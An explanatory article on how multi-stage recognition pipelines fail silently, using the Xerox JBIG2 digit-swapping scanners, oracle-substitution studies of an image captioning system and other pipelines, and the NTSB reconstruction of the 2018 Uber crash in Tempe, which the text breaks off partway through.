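# How Multi-Stage Perception Systems Fail in Ways Designers and Auditors Miss

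## How a recognition pipeline works and how it can go wrong

A recognition system takes in an image, a sound or a sensor reading and gives back a description of it, such as the words someone spoke, the name that goes with a face, or the position of a pedestrian. Most such systems are pipelines, in which data pass through several stages in order and each stage uses the output of earlier ones. The software in a self-driving car, for example, may clean up the camera picture, find the objects in it, follow each object from frame to frame, and then predict where it will go. A stage can be a learned model, a rule written by a programmer, or a person who checks results. *Commonsense Reasoning in Computer Vision* (Mahmud, Barua and colleagues, 2026) divides vision systems that draw on background knowledge into four stages: perceiving the image, retrieving relevant facts, combining the two, and reasoning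 about the result.

An interface is whatever one stage passes to the next, such as a list of words, a box around an object or a score between 0 and 1. It nearly always carries less information than the earlier stage had, and later stages cannot recover what it leaves out. This makes some errors very hard to detect from the pipeline's final output. The example of an office scanner shows why, and requires no knowledge of machine learning.

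### The scanner that changed digits

On July 24, 2013, the German computer scientist David Kriesel was looking at a printout of a building plan that a company had scanned on a Xerox WorkCentre, a combined scanner, copier and printer. The plan gave each room's floor area in a small box. Kriesel's *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents* reports that one room was labeled as about 22 square meters and the clearly much larger room next to it as 14. According to ITPro's *Xerox rushes to patch number swapping scanning flaw*, 21.11 had become 14.13. Nothing about the printout looked damaged. A cost table from the same machine had an 85 instead of the original 65, and people noticed only because such tables normally run in ascending order.

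The machine was producing wrong digits by copying pieces of the picture from one place on the page to another. Text recognition, the software that turns a picture of a page into searchable characters, often confuses digits, but Kriesel had turned it off, and the wrong digits were part of the picture itself. A few stray pixels could not explain them either, because the false eights had the dent on the left side that a proper 8 has and a 6 lacks. In a later test, described in *Xerox investigating latest mangling test findings*, Kriesel enlarged a scan and found groups of digits that matched pixel for pixel. His test sheet had already been printed and scanned once, which had added small specks, so two printed eights on it should have differed slightly unless the machine had copied one over the other.

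It did so to save space. The scanners stored black-and-white pages in the JBIG2 format. *The JPEG XL Image Coding System* (Sneyers, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2025) explains that this format dates from 2000 and relies on pattern matching and substitution. The software cuts the page into small patches, typically one connected blob of ink each, and compares every patch with the ones it has already stored. If a new patch is close enough to a stored one, the software discards it and records only a position and a reference to the stored shape. When someone opens the file, the viewer draws the stored shape at every recorded position. A page of text contains the letter e hundreds of times, so storing it once saves a lot of space.

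The result depends on how similar two patches must be to count as a match. At 200 dots per inch, a digit in seven-point Arial is about 14 pixels high, and a 6 differs from an 8 by a gap of a few pixels in the upper right. The comparison that takes the least computation is to lay one patch over the other and count the pixels that differ. That count can't distinguish specks of dust scattered over the digit from a missing stroke. *Model-based Iterative Restoration for Binary Document Image Compression with Dictionary Learning* (2017) notes that measures more sensitive to clusters of differing pixels work better. It calls their failures substitution errors and reports no known method that claimed a rate of zero.

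A JBIG2 encoder can correct this by storing, with each reference, a small image of the difference between the original patch and its stand-in, so the viewer can restore the original exactly. Xerox's software seems to have skipped this step. Kriesel could not read the code, so he inferred the mechanism from the published format and the scans. Xerox later confirmed the main part of his account.

The scanning pipeline consists of a sensor that captures the page, a matcher that sorts the patches, a viewer that redraws them, and a person who reads the result. The fault lay in the matcher. The viewer correctly redrew what it received, which was a complete and well-formed set of shapes and list of positions that no longer contained the 6. Nobody can discover the error from the file alone, however good their tools. *Conference call with Xerox*, which Kriesel wrote on the evening of the call, reports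 that he argued to the company's engineers that they could not prove him wrong if he called a JBIG2 document incorrect. Francis Tse, who designed imaging systems for Xerox, agreed.

A silent failure is a wrong output that looks normal and triggers no fault message. Most compression damage is visible. An over-compressed JPEG photograph turns blocky and blurred, and a reader who can barely make out a number knows not to trust it. In the Xerox scans, however, the wrong digits were crisp. Kriesel caught them using information from outside the pipeline, namely the drawn size of a room and the order of a table. Most numbers on most documents come with no such check. Wrong digits are also harder to spot than wrong letters, which tend to produce misspelled words, because a number like 14.13 looks as valid as 21.11.

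### What Xerox said, and how long it took

Kriesel reported the problem to Xerox the next day. Support staff at every level he reached had never heard of it, and some reproduced it on their own machines. Kriesel says in *Xerox scanning errors reproduced* that Xerox's German office at first thought he was joking. After a week without a solution, he wrote a blog post about the problem, and the story spread worldwide.

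In the company's first statement, on August 6, Tse attributed the problem to the combination of compression level and resolution. He pointed to an existing warning beside the quality settings in the machines' web interface that "character substitution errors may occur with some originals" at the "normal" level. So Xerox's engineers had known about substitution and considered it acceptable in exchange for smaller files. They had named the riskiest of the three levels "normal." The other two were "higher," the factory default, and "highest."

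The next day, in *Update on Scanning Issue*, Rick Dastin, the Xerox president in charge of office products, assured customers that they would not see substitution at the factory settings. A customer replied on August 8 that tests on two other models still showed it, even at the highest quality. Xerox answered that it was confident those images showed something else. Kriesel then reproduced the fault on a WorkCentre 7545 at the "higher" setting and an ample 300 dots per inch. Two days later, *All three compression modes mangling numbers on Xerox WorkCentre 7545* reported the same fault at the remaining setting. The sizes of Kriesel's three files, 21, 34 and 67 kilobytes, showed that the settings were taking effect, but all three files contained wrong numbers.

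On August 11 Dastin conceded that a software bug was also causing substitutions at the default and highest levels. Kriesel writes in *Xerox scanning issue fully confirmed, indeed software bug* that Xerox told him by phone that the bug affected every compression mode on a whole range of devices. Xerox's *Scanning Software Patches Ready* (2013) lists the patches, which the company released in waves from August 22 to October 10. The version Kriesel tested before the release removed pattern matching altogether.

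Substitution at the "normal" level was a design choice, and the company had known of the risk for years. The Register's *Patching Xerox's number-changing photocopy phlaw will take weeks* (2013) reports that Dastin told the BBC that 14 models going back to 2005 used JBIG2. Substitution at the other two levels was a mistake that apparently nobody at Xerox had noticed. Kriesel says the mistake was eight years old and, based on resellers' figures, affected hundreds of thousands of machines. It is unclear how many received the patch, because Xerox sells through dealers and had no central list of customers. Kriesel writes that Germany's federal office for information security banned JBIG2 for archives in March 2015, while Sneyers and colleagues describe only a recommendation by German and Swiss government bodies against using the format.

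The fault changed numbers on invoices and building plans, yet it lasted eight years, mainly because nobody had a reason to compare a clean-looking scan with its original, digit by digit. The warning appeared on a settings page and in manuals of some 300 pages, where the person pressing the scan button would never see it. Support staff did not know about the risk, although the engineers did.

### Opacity

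People who depend on a system often cannot see how it gets from its input to its output. This is usually called opacity. *Data over dialogue* (2025) adopts the researcher Jenna Burrell's division of opacity into intentional concealment, technical illiteracy, and what she calls cognitive mismatch.

Concealment means keeping a system's workings secret. Kriesel could study the JBIG2 format because it is a public standard, but Xerox's encoder was proprietary. He had to infer from dents in images of the digit 8 what someone with the code could have established in an afternoon.

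Technical complexity is an obstacle even when nothing is secret. Burrell's "illiteracy" refers to users who lack the training to follow the system. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, add that experts face this obstacle too. A person may be able to understand every part of a system and still be unable to check it, because it has too many parts and connections or because the next version arrives before the review is done. Wood and Rebera call this opacity in practice.

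Learned features are another source of opacity. A neural network adjusts its internal numbers during training until its outputs are correct, and the patterns it ends up using need not correspond to anything a person has a word for. Printing out all the numbers does not make these patterns understandable. Burrell describes this as a mismatch between optimization over a huge number of dimensions and reasoning on a human scale, and Wood and Rebera count it as opacity in principle. The Xerox scanners did not have this problem because a programmer had written their matching rule. Once Xerox's engineers accepted that there was a bug, they found it within days, whereas a learned matcher would have had no faulty line of code to find.

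Neural networks now compress images too, so that comparison is no longer hypothetical. Hofer and Böhme (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Miscompressions*, ran 552 test images through such systems and inspected the results by eye. In one picture, the numbers 2264-7668 came back as 2254-7664, perfectly sharp, and Google's text recognition read the same wrong digits. In another, an 8 had become what people would read as a 6. A JPEG of the first picture at the same file size was so visibly degraded that nobody would have relied on its numbers. Hofer and Böhme treat such changes of meaning as new with neural compression, but the scanners had already produced them with a hand-written rule, though in that case the cause could be fixed.

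Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity and AI*, complains that discussions of black boxes rarely ask *to whom* a system is opaque. He distinguishes systems that are opaque only to their users, systems that are also opaque to experts, and systems that no expert could ever see into. The scanner's "normal" setting was opaque to customers and to Xerox's own support staff, but clear to the engineers who designed it. This kind of opacity, which took up a week of Kriesel's time in 2013, comes from an organization failing to pass on what it knows and is probably the easiest kind to fix.

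### Five stages at 99 percent

Suppose a pipeline has five stages, each of them right 99% of the time, and a mistake at any stage spoils the final output. If the mistakes are independent, meaning that a mistake at one stage makes a mistake at another neither more nor less likely, the chance that all five get it right is 0.99 multiplied by itself five times:

0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.951

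About one output in twenty is wrong, even though no single stage is wrong more than once in a hundred times. This calculation is a useful warning against judging a pipeline by its parts, but it predicts real error rates poorly because the stages of a real pipeline are hardly ever independent.

Some inputs are hard for every stage. Suppose a scanner has five stages and 2% of its pages are in very small print. Each stage is right only 60% of the time on those pages and 99.8% of the time on the rest.

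| Pages | Share of all pages | Each stage right | All five stages right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small print | 2% | 60% | 8% |
| Everything else | 98% | 99.8% | 99% |
| All pages together | 100% | 99% | 97% |

Each stage still scores 99% overall, so testing the stages separately would reveal nothing unusual. The whole pipeline scores 97%, better than the 95% predicted by adding up the stages' error rates, because the mistakes fall on the same few pages. An engineer who expected 95% would be pleased with 97%, even though the pipeline is nearly useless on small print.

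Shared weaknesses like this occur in practice. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) examines five detectors meant to tell AI-generated pictures from photographs, with a final step that combines their verdicts. The detectors run in parallel rather than in sequence, but here too, using several is meant to be safer than relying on one. Three of the five use the same faint noise pattern in the image, which JPEG compression alters. One badly compressed picture can therefore mislead all three at once, so their combined verdicts are little more reliable than one.

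Independence also fails because a stage's accuracy depends on its input. Engineers often test a stage on clean inputs, but in service it receives the previous stage's output. If that output is slightly degraded and the four later stages are each only 97% accurate on it, the chance of a correct result drops to 0.99 × 0.97⁴, or about 88%. *Diff-ICMH* (2025), a study of compression for images that software will analyze, describes this effect: compressed images no longer resemble natural ones closely enough, and errors spread through the steps that extract features from them.

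*Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer* (2026) tests a system that answers questions about optical illusions, including whether two patches have the same color, and can call a tool that reads color values. JPEG compression shifts the average color of a region by a few steps. The tool then correctly returns two different values for patches that started out identical, and the model treats the tiny gap as a real difference. Compression also leaves a thin gray fringe where two colors meet, which the model reports as a boundary line. According to the paper, the two weaknesses compound because the model is bad at judging very small pixel differences and compression reliably produces them. The answer is wrong even though no person would notice the compression and the color tool works as designed. Engineers call dependence between stages entanglement when it is so strong that nobody can judge or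 change one stage on its own.

### Group bias, hidden slices and isolated errors

An overall error rate of 3% doesn't show whether a system makes errors more often for one group than for another. If it does, and the groups were defined before the test, the system has a group bias. For example, a face-matching system might make mistakes more often with women than with men. To detect this bias, testers need a group label for each person in the test data and enough people in each group to distinguish a real difference from chance.

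Errors may also concentrate on inputs that share a property nobody thought to list. A slice is any subset of inputs with a property in common, and a hidden slice is one where errors gather unnoticed. Small print was at least part of the hidden slice for the Xerox scanners. Xerox (2013) described "stress documents" in its question-and-answer sheet, meaning documents that combine small fonts, poor legibility and stray pixels or have been scanned several times. Kriesel disputed part of that description, since the sixes that turned into eights had been perfectly readable on paper. He suspected that specks left by repeated scanning played a part, but was not sure. Exactly which documents belong to the slice is still uncertain.

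Comparing named groups of documents can miss a problem with small print. An auditor might have compared the scanner's error rates on invoices and building plans, or on German and English documents. If each group had contained the same share of small print, the rates would have matched and the scanner would have passed.

An overall score can even move in the opposite direction from the score on one part of the data. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) tested another set of detectors for AI-made pictures, using a measure on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. As compression got heavier, one detector's overall score fell from 0.835 to 0.775, but its score on pictures from one image generator, BigGAN, rose from 0.934 to 0.984. BigGAN's images are enlarged from a smaller size, and they react oddly to being compressed again. The drop on all the other generators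 hid this rise until the researchers broke the score down by generator. They could do that because each picture was labelled with its generator, but pages of small print that someone has scanned twice carry no such label.

The remaining errors are isolated, meaning they have no known condition in common with any others. An error may seem isolated only because nobody has found the condition it shares. Kriesel wrote in his headline that the machines altered numbers *randomly*, which seemed a fair description of one WorkCentre 7556. It scanned the same plan three times and produced different wrong numbers each time, whereas a WorkCentre 7535 made the same mistakes on every run. Even on the 7556, though, chance determined only which wrong number came out. It was not by chance that the errors affected small, similar-looking digits on a page full of them. Hofer and Böhme similarly describe neural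 compression errors as seemingly unpredictable, yet these errors occur mostly in small details of a picture and rarely affect large single objects on plain backgrounds.

Any judgment that an error is isolated is therefore provisional. An auditor can test it by guessing which condition causes the error, producing many inputs that meet that condition, and checking whether the error recurs. Kriesel printed sheets of digits in seven-point Arial, scanned them, and used text recognition to compare the scans with the original. Because text recognition makes its own mistakes, he had to check every mismatch by hand. He also put the sheet online for others to try. Readers kept asking how many pages they would have to scan to see a false digit, and in all of his tests one page had been enough.

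## An image captioning system: finding which stage is to blame

Only one stage, the matcher, was at fault in the Xerox scanners, but in other pipelines every stage is slightly wrong on almost every input, and engineers have to decide which one to work on first. To make this decision by experiment, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2017), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, had people correct the output of one stage, ran the rest of the pipeline on the corrected version, and measured how much the final result improved.

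This method is generally called oracle substitution. It replaces a stage's output with a correct one to measure how much that stage's errors reduce the whole system's performance. Devi Parikh and Larry Zitnick had already used people in place of parts of vision systems in 2011. Nushi and colleagues worked with the system's designers to keep each correction close to something the designers could build, so that they could use the results to decide what to do next.

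### From picture to sentence

The system in the experiment writes one-sentence descriptions of photographs. As Nushi, Kamar and Horvitz note in *Towards Accountable AI* (2018), it was one of the winners of a 2015 captioning contest and the blueprint for software that describes pictures to people with impaired vision. Many of those users can't compare the caption with the picture, so a fluent caption that names the wrong object gives them no sign of the error.

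The pipeline starts with a word detector, which lists words that might belong in a photograph's caption, each with a score. Its vocabulary is limited to the 1,000 most common words in its training captions. For one photograph, the list began with *snowboard* (0.96), *snow* (0.94) and *man* (0.89), with *skis* further down at 0.71.

A language model then turns the words into sentences, without access to the photograph, and passes on the 500 it rates most probable. Here it rated "A man riding skis on a snowy mountain" much more probable than "A man flying through the air on a snowboard." Finally, a caption reranker compares the sentences with the photograph, also weighs their probability and length, and picks one, in this case the snowboard sentence.

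### Correcting one stage at a time

Nushi and colleagues drew 1,000 photographs at random from MSCOCO, a public collection of captioned pictures, and hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Five workers rated each caption from 1 to 5, and a caption counted as satisfactory if most of them gave it a 4 or 5. The system's own captions were satisfactory for 57.8% of the photographs.

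In other tasks, workers corrected the output of each stage. For the detector, they looked at the photograph and added or removed objects and activities. For the language model, they saw only the sentences, because the model doesn't take the photograph as input either. They marked sentences that made no sense or read badly, and the researchers deleted those. For the reranker, workers saw the photograph with the ten top-ranked captions in random order and chose up to three that fit. The most popular choice became the new caption.

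| Stage corrected | Satisfactory captions | Gain in percentage points | Maximum cost of corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | | |
| Word detector | 68.0% | 10.2 | $450 |
| Language model | 59.3% | 1.5 | $900 |
| Caption reranker | 73.6% | 15.8 | $250 |
| All three | 86.9% | 29.1 | $1,600 |

Correcting the reranker produced a gain 50% larger than correcting the detector did, and it cost less. The designers had expected a better detector to help more, which was reasonable because the detector's lists were poor. Workers judged that only 44% of the objects it listed belonged there, although it did better on activities, at 80%.

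One reason is that corrected words still went through the language model, which often couldn't make a sensible sentence out of them. From one corrected list of activities, it produced "A woman holding an office." Another reason is that a better caption was often already among the reranker's top ten. The workers' vote changed the caption for 76.9% of the photographs, and for 46.1% no worker chose the system's caption. The reranker often selected sentences containing words the detector had scored low, so the paper recommends giving more weight to the match between caption and image.

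Workers could delete the language model's bad sentences but could not write good ones, so its gain of 1.5 points measures only the value of filtering out bad sentences. Most captions with language mistakes also had other faults. A language model that wrote better sentences might have added much more, especially in combination with a better detector.

The separate gains add up to 27.5 points, slightly less than the joint gain of 29.1. The totals are close because two opposite effects nearly cancel, so their closeness doesn't show that the stages hardly affect each other. The sum counts a photograph twice if either a detector fix or a reranker fix alone would rescue its caption, and omits it if the caption needs both fixes. The joint figure counts each of these photographs once. The remaining difference of 1.6 points amounts to 16 photographs, few enough that a fresh set of raters might erase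 it.

There is better evidence that some captions needed several fixes. For 19.2% of the photographs, most workers found no suitable caption in the top ten, so reranking alone could have produced satisfactory captions for at most about 81%. Correcting all three stages produced them for 86.9%, so the corrections to the earlier stages must have added good captions to the list.

The researchers also computed five automatic scores, which compare a caption with captions written by people. All five were higher after correcting the reranker than after correcting any other single stage. But BLEU-4, which counts shared four-word sequences, would have misled the designers about combining the fixes. People found far more captions satisfactory after all the corrections than after the reranker corrections alone, yet BLEU-4 was slightly lower, at 0.315 instead of 0.320.

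### When a fix makes things worse

Some captions show why assigning blame is hard. One mentioned a blender that was not in the picture. The detector had listed *blender* with a score of only 0.57, the language model had built an implausible sentence around the word, and the reranker had chosen that sentence despite the low score. Any of the three stages could have prevented the error. This is an example of entanglement, because nobody can say how much of the mistake belongs to the reranker without knowing what it would have done with better sentences.

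Another photograph showed a teddy bear wearing glasses. The detector wrongly included *computer* in its list. Correcting the list to contain only the prominent words made the caption worse, and it described a person instead of a bear. The language model rates a bear in glasses as improbable, so it wrote a more ordinary sentence. An error is called non-monotonic when correcting one stage makes the final output worse, as it did here.

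It also showed up faintly in the averages. Correcting only the detector's objects raised the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8% to 69.1%, but correcting both objects and activities raised it only to 68.0%. Correcting only the activities lowered it to 57.1%. The detector corrections made captions more accurate and slightly less fluent.

Nushi and colleagues point out that engineers may tune a later stage to compensate for an earlier one's mistakes, and the compensation does harm once the mistakes are gone. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) showed in *Fixes That Fail* that retraining the later stages isn't always enough to solve this. They studied a system for self-driving cars that estimates distance from two cameras side by side, using the fact that nearby points shift much more between the two pictures than distant points do. One model measures the shift, a fixed formula converts it into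 a three-dimensional map, and separate models find cars and pedestrians on the map.

The researchers swapped in a model of the shift with a lower average error, 1.21 instead of 1.28, and retrained everything after it. With one of the detectors they tried, the score for finding cars fell from 39.91 to 38.75 out of 100. The new model was more accurate within 20 meters but less accurate beyond that, where most cars are.

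The same detector's score for pedestrians dropped from 34.42 to 27.64, even though the test covered only people within 20 meters, where the map had improved. Wu and colleagues traced this to the training data, which included distant pedestrians whose outlines had become noisier. When they trained the detector on nearby pedestrians only, the better map raised its score from 30.53 to 34.20.

They also tried a perfect map, and the car score rose to 68.06. Perfecting the first stage would therefore gain 28 points, even though a small real improvement lost one. An oracle substitution shows how much a stage's errors lower the score, but engineers can't assume that a partial improvement will bring part of the gain. Nushi and colleagues suggest testing partial corrections too. The risk is greatest where companies update a system one component at a time, and a software update caused Waymo's trouble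 with stopped school buses in 2025.

### Sorting failures by topic

The captioning experiment showed which stage to improve but not which photographs were likely to fail. *Towards Accountable AI*, by three of the experiment's four researchers, describes Pandora, a tool they built to identify those photographs. Pandora groups the same 1,000 photographs by the objects in them and trains a decision tree, a short chain of yes-or-no questions, to predict whether people will like a caption.

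Overall, 57.8% of captions were satisfactory, but the share varied widely between groups of photographs. It was 100% for a group of vegetable pictures, 80% for baseball, and 45.5% for a group showing men with phones, ties and hats. These groups are hidden slices, meaning that nobody had listed them for testing. With about 30 groups, the average group has only about 33 photographs, so the exact percentages don't mean much.

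Pandora can also group photographs by what the detector reports, which exposes a different problem, false detections. Captions were satisfactory for 62.8% of the pictures in which the detector reported baseball, compared with 80% of those that people put in the baseball group. The detector was reporting baseball in pictures that had none. It also reported a cat in 20% of all photographs, when only 3.8% contained one. At least four out of five of its cat reports were therefore false, so a cat report is a useful warning sign of an error in the system.

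A single decision tree for all topics, based on what people saw in the photographs, predicted satisfaction correctly 59.7% of the time, hardly better than always guessing "satisfactory." Separate trees for each topic reached 75.6%, though part of the gain came from topics like vegetables, where always guessing "satisfactory" is right every time. Trees that used only the detector's words did at least as well, at 78.6%, so a system could flag its doubtful captions while in use, without a person checking them.

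Pandora finds conditions that correlate with failure, but it can't show what would fix the failures. Its groups also depend on nameable objects, so if captions failed mostly on blurred photographs, the groups would probably not reveal it.

### A perfect crop that breaks 18 answers

Researchers still use oracle substitution on much newer systems. In *Show Me the Answer*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) built a system that finds things on dashboards, the screens of charts that companies use to track sales or web traffic. A user might ask for the highest bar in the top-right bar chart. One stage finds that chart and crops the picture to it. The next stage finds the bar in the cropped image and draws a box around it.

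A box counts as correct if the area it shares with a box drawn by a person is more than half the total area the two boxes cover. For 414 requests, the researchers compared the system's answers with those it gave when they supplied a correct, hand-drawn crop of the chart.

| | Right with correct crop | Wrong with correct crop | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right with the system's own crop | 222 | 18 | 240 |
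| Wrong with the system's own crop | 30 | 144 | 174 |
| Total | 252 | 162 | 414 |

Perfecting the first stage would raise the number of right answers from 240 to 252. The gain is only 12 because the correct crop fixed 30 wrong answers but made 18 right ones wrong. Comparing only the two totals would have missed those 18. The paper doesn't explain most of them, but some may be borderline cases, in which a slightly different crop moves the final box just across the one-half mark.

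The first stage failed on 38 requests, but the system still gave the right answer on 14 of them. A crop can fall short of the one-half mark and still contain the bar the user asked for. An engineer who counted each stage's errors separately would have wrongly blamed the first stage for system failures on those 14 requests.

The reverse happened in 15 cases, where the first stage's crop counted as correct and the second stage succeeded on the hand-drawn crop, but the whole system failed. Suppose a crop includes 60% of a chart and nothing else. Its overlap is 0.6, so it passes, but the target bar may be in the missing 40%. Zhang and colleagues blame the pass mark, which is based on how well the crop fits the chart, even though the next stage needs a crop that contains the target. They propose a wider margin or an explicit check that the target is inside the crop.

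Removing the first stage cut accuracy on the test set from 66.8% to 26.2%, so the stage matters despite the small gain of 12 from oracle substitution. Oracle substitution measures only what engineers can still gain by improving a stage, so they have to remove the stage to learn how much the system depends on it.

### What the method needs

Nushi and colleagues say their method requires a system with separate stages, clearly defined inputs and outputs, and intermediate results that people can read. People can correct a list of words or redraw a box around a chart, but many newer systems pass long lists of learned numbers between stages. The driving model in *Li-ViP3D++* (Halinkovic, Masarykova and colleagues, 2026), for instance, turns its laser scans into a map with 256 learned values at each point, and a crowdworker could not tell which of those values are wrong. For such a system, researchers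 would need sensors, a simulator or labeled data to supply the right answers, or they would have to look for lost information inside the trained network.

The method also tests only the fixes that someone thought to include. For one photograph, the missing word was *guitar*, which no correction could add to the caption because it was not among the system's 1,000 words. Another photograph showed a horse in an unlikely situation. Its word list included *horse* before and after correction, but the language model produced no sentence that described the scene. Giving the language model the photograph as input might have helped, but the experiment covered only fixes to single stages of the existing design. Nushi and colleagues mention such redesigns as a possible extension.

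Even when the right fix is on the list, a disappointing result doesn't show that the stage is working well. Alzahrani (2026) shows this in *Verify Claims, Not Scores* with an investment program in a simulated market. One stage guesses whether the market is in a boom, a stagnation or a crisis. The next generates scenarios of future returns, and a later one chooses investments. The guesses were bad, but replacing them with the true market state brought no measurable benefit. The scenario generator preserved only 29% of the difference in average returns between a boom and a crisis, so it would have hidden almost any improvement in the guesses. Alzahrani therefore marks the guessing stage as "unresolved." The activity corrections in the captioning system deserve the same label, because the language model may have hidden their value.

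### Separate stages or one network

All this assumes that a system has stages. The alternative is end-to-end design, in which engineers train one network to go from the raw input to the final output. People have long argued over which is better, especially those who build self-driving cars.

The main argument against dividing a system into stages is that each stage passes too little information to the next. As Halinkovic and colleagues describe it, a conventional driving pipeline may give its prediction stage only facts like another car's position, speed and acceleration. An end-to-end network can also use brake lights, turn signals or a pedestrian's posture. They add that existing pipelines have no practical way to stop errors from building up between stages while running in real time.

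*End-to-End Voice Intent Recognition for Spontaneous Human-Drone Interaction with Naive Users* (2026) provides an example from speech, comparing ways of interpreting spoken commands to a drone. A pipeline that first transcribed the speech with Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognizer, interpreted 79% of explicit commands correctly. With transcripts typed by people, the figure was 96%, so transcription errors lowered accuracy by 17 percentage points. The best end-to-end models, which produce no transcript, reached 93% or 94%, but another end-to-end model reached only 68%.

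Language-model pipelines also do badly when later stages lack access to the original input. *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* (2026) splits problems into four steps, each of which receives only the previous step's output. On three of the four models tested, this did worse than asking for the answer in one step, even with no fault present. When the researchers planted a wrong value in the first step, recovery depended on whether later steps could rederive the correct one. The captioning system's language model could not do this because it never received the photograph.

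The main argument for building a system in stages is that mistakes are easier to find and fix. A practitioner interviewed for *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (2026) said that end-to-end driving models are far harder to debug than pipelines with clear interfaces. An end-to-end model may learn to associate a red light with moving forward, and it has no intermediate output where an engineer could spot the mistake. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of the field, raises the same concern about verification and safety guarantees. Engineers can also upgrade one stage of a pipeline without rebuilding the rest, although the results of Wu and colleagues show that they should then retest the whole system.

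Training all the stages together would remove some of the mismatches that Wu and colleagues found, but they warn that it would not fix every problem. One early stage may serve many later ones with conflicting requirements, and large companies run systems of thousands of models, some of them controlled by an outside supplier.

It is also unclear how different the two designs are. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) compared end-to-end speech models with pipelines that combine Whisper with a text model, using the same text model on both sides where possible. When Ultravox, an open end-to-end model, and its matching pipeline both misjudged the topic of a news item, they gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time. Billa also found the words of the transcript inside the network and showed that its answers depended on them. In effect, Ultravox contains a pipeline with an interface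 that nobody can easily read or correct. Another model, Qwen2-Audio, behaved differently from its matching pipeline but was no more accurate.

Accuracy also doesn't clearly favor either pipelines or end-to-end models. In Billa's tests, Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model that newer ones have since replaced, judged whether sentences were positive or negative. Its score fell by 10.2 points when background chatter was as loud as the speaker, while the strongest pipeline's fell by 2.6. Gemini scored higher than the pipeline in quiet conditions but lower in the noise. *Hearing to Translate* (2025) reports the opposite effect of noise for speech translation: end-to-end models coped better with it, although pipelines were more reliable overall. The two studies used different tasks and models, so a developer choosing a design would have to test both in the conditions of actual use.

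Many researchers in autonomous driving now favor a compromise. According to *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving*, they keep recognizable stages, such as perception, prediction and planning, but train them together toward the final goal. An engineer can still inspect the perception stage's output. That output helps locate faults only if the later stages rely on it, and one way to test this is to replace it with correct output.

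## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe: a pedestrian whose label kept changing

On the evening of March 18, 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added its own sensors and driving software. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, from about 107 meters away, and tracked her until the crash, but it never braked for her. The car was slowing slightly because it was due to turn right at the next intersection.

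The software worked in separate stages, and it recorded how it classified Herzberg at each moment and where it predicted she would go. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, used these records to reconstruct the crash. Its *Vehicle Automation Report* describes how the software worked, and its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the Board's conclusions about the causes.

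### From sensors to steering

The car sensed its surroundings with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with pulses of laser light. The next stages tracked and classified the objects the sensors detected. Tracking joined successive detections of an object into a history of positions, from which the software could work out the object's speed and direction. Classification labeled each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other," which meant unknown.

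The software then assigned the object a goal, a prediction of what an object with that label would usually do. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. An "other" object had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no goal either, but the software could project their path from their observed speed as long as it kept labeling them as pedestrians.

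Path prediction combined the goal with the tracking history to produce several possible routes for the object. If one of them crossed the car's own route, the motion planning stage changed the car's speed or steering.

The label was therefore an important interface, because it determined both the goal and whether the software could use the object's history. When the label changed, the software ignored all of the object's earlier positions and predicted its path as if it had just appeared. The NTSB doesn't give Uber's reason for this rule, but it would make sense if a new label usually meant a new object, such as a cyclist emerging from behind a parked car.

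### The last 5.6 seconds

The first label in the table came from the radar and the rest from the lidar.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | In the car's way? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | No |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still | No |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | No |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | No |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, changing several times | Standing still or along the next lane | No |
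| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | No |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | No |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still | Partly |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's own lane | Fully |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's own lane | Fully |

Herzberg was walking from the car's left to its right the whole time. The software needed at least two positions to detect movement, and each time it changed her label, it kept only one. At 4.2 seconds before impact, the sensors had been detecting her for more than a second, but the software had just relabeled her a vehicle and predicted that she would stay still. By 3.9 seconds, it had kept that label long enough to build up a new history, but it wrongly predicted that she would travel along the lane because it assumed vehicles do. It made the same two mistakes in the same order when it relabeled her a bicycle.

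A short history gave the software little basis for correcting a wrong goal. Herzberg was walking at about 1.6 meters per second, judging by the width of the lanes. Between 2.6 and 2.5 seconds before impact she moved about 16 centimeters sideways, which is easy to overlook in an object classified as a bicycle. Since the lidar first detected her, she had moved about four meters sideways, the full width of a lane. That movement would have been hard to reconcile with a bicycle traveling along the lane, but the software was no longer using the longer record.

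At 1.5 seconds before impact, she was partly in the car's lane. The software again classified her as a stationary "other" object and planned to steer around her on the right. She was walking to the right, so this would have taken the car toward where she was heading. Three tenths of a second later, the plan no longer worked and the software recognized an emergency. It did so because it detected her already in its lane, and it still had not predicted that she would cross the road.

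### What the lost seconds cost

The software could brake at no more than 7 m/s², meaning that the car lost at most 7 meters per second of speed in each second. At 45 mph, or 20.1 meters per second, the distance needed to stop is the speed squared divided by twice the braking rate:

20.1² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 29 meters

At a steady 45 mph, the car would cover those 29 meters in 1.4 seconds. So if full braking had been available at once, the software would have had to start braking about 1.4 seconds before the car would otherwise have reached her.

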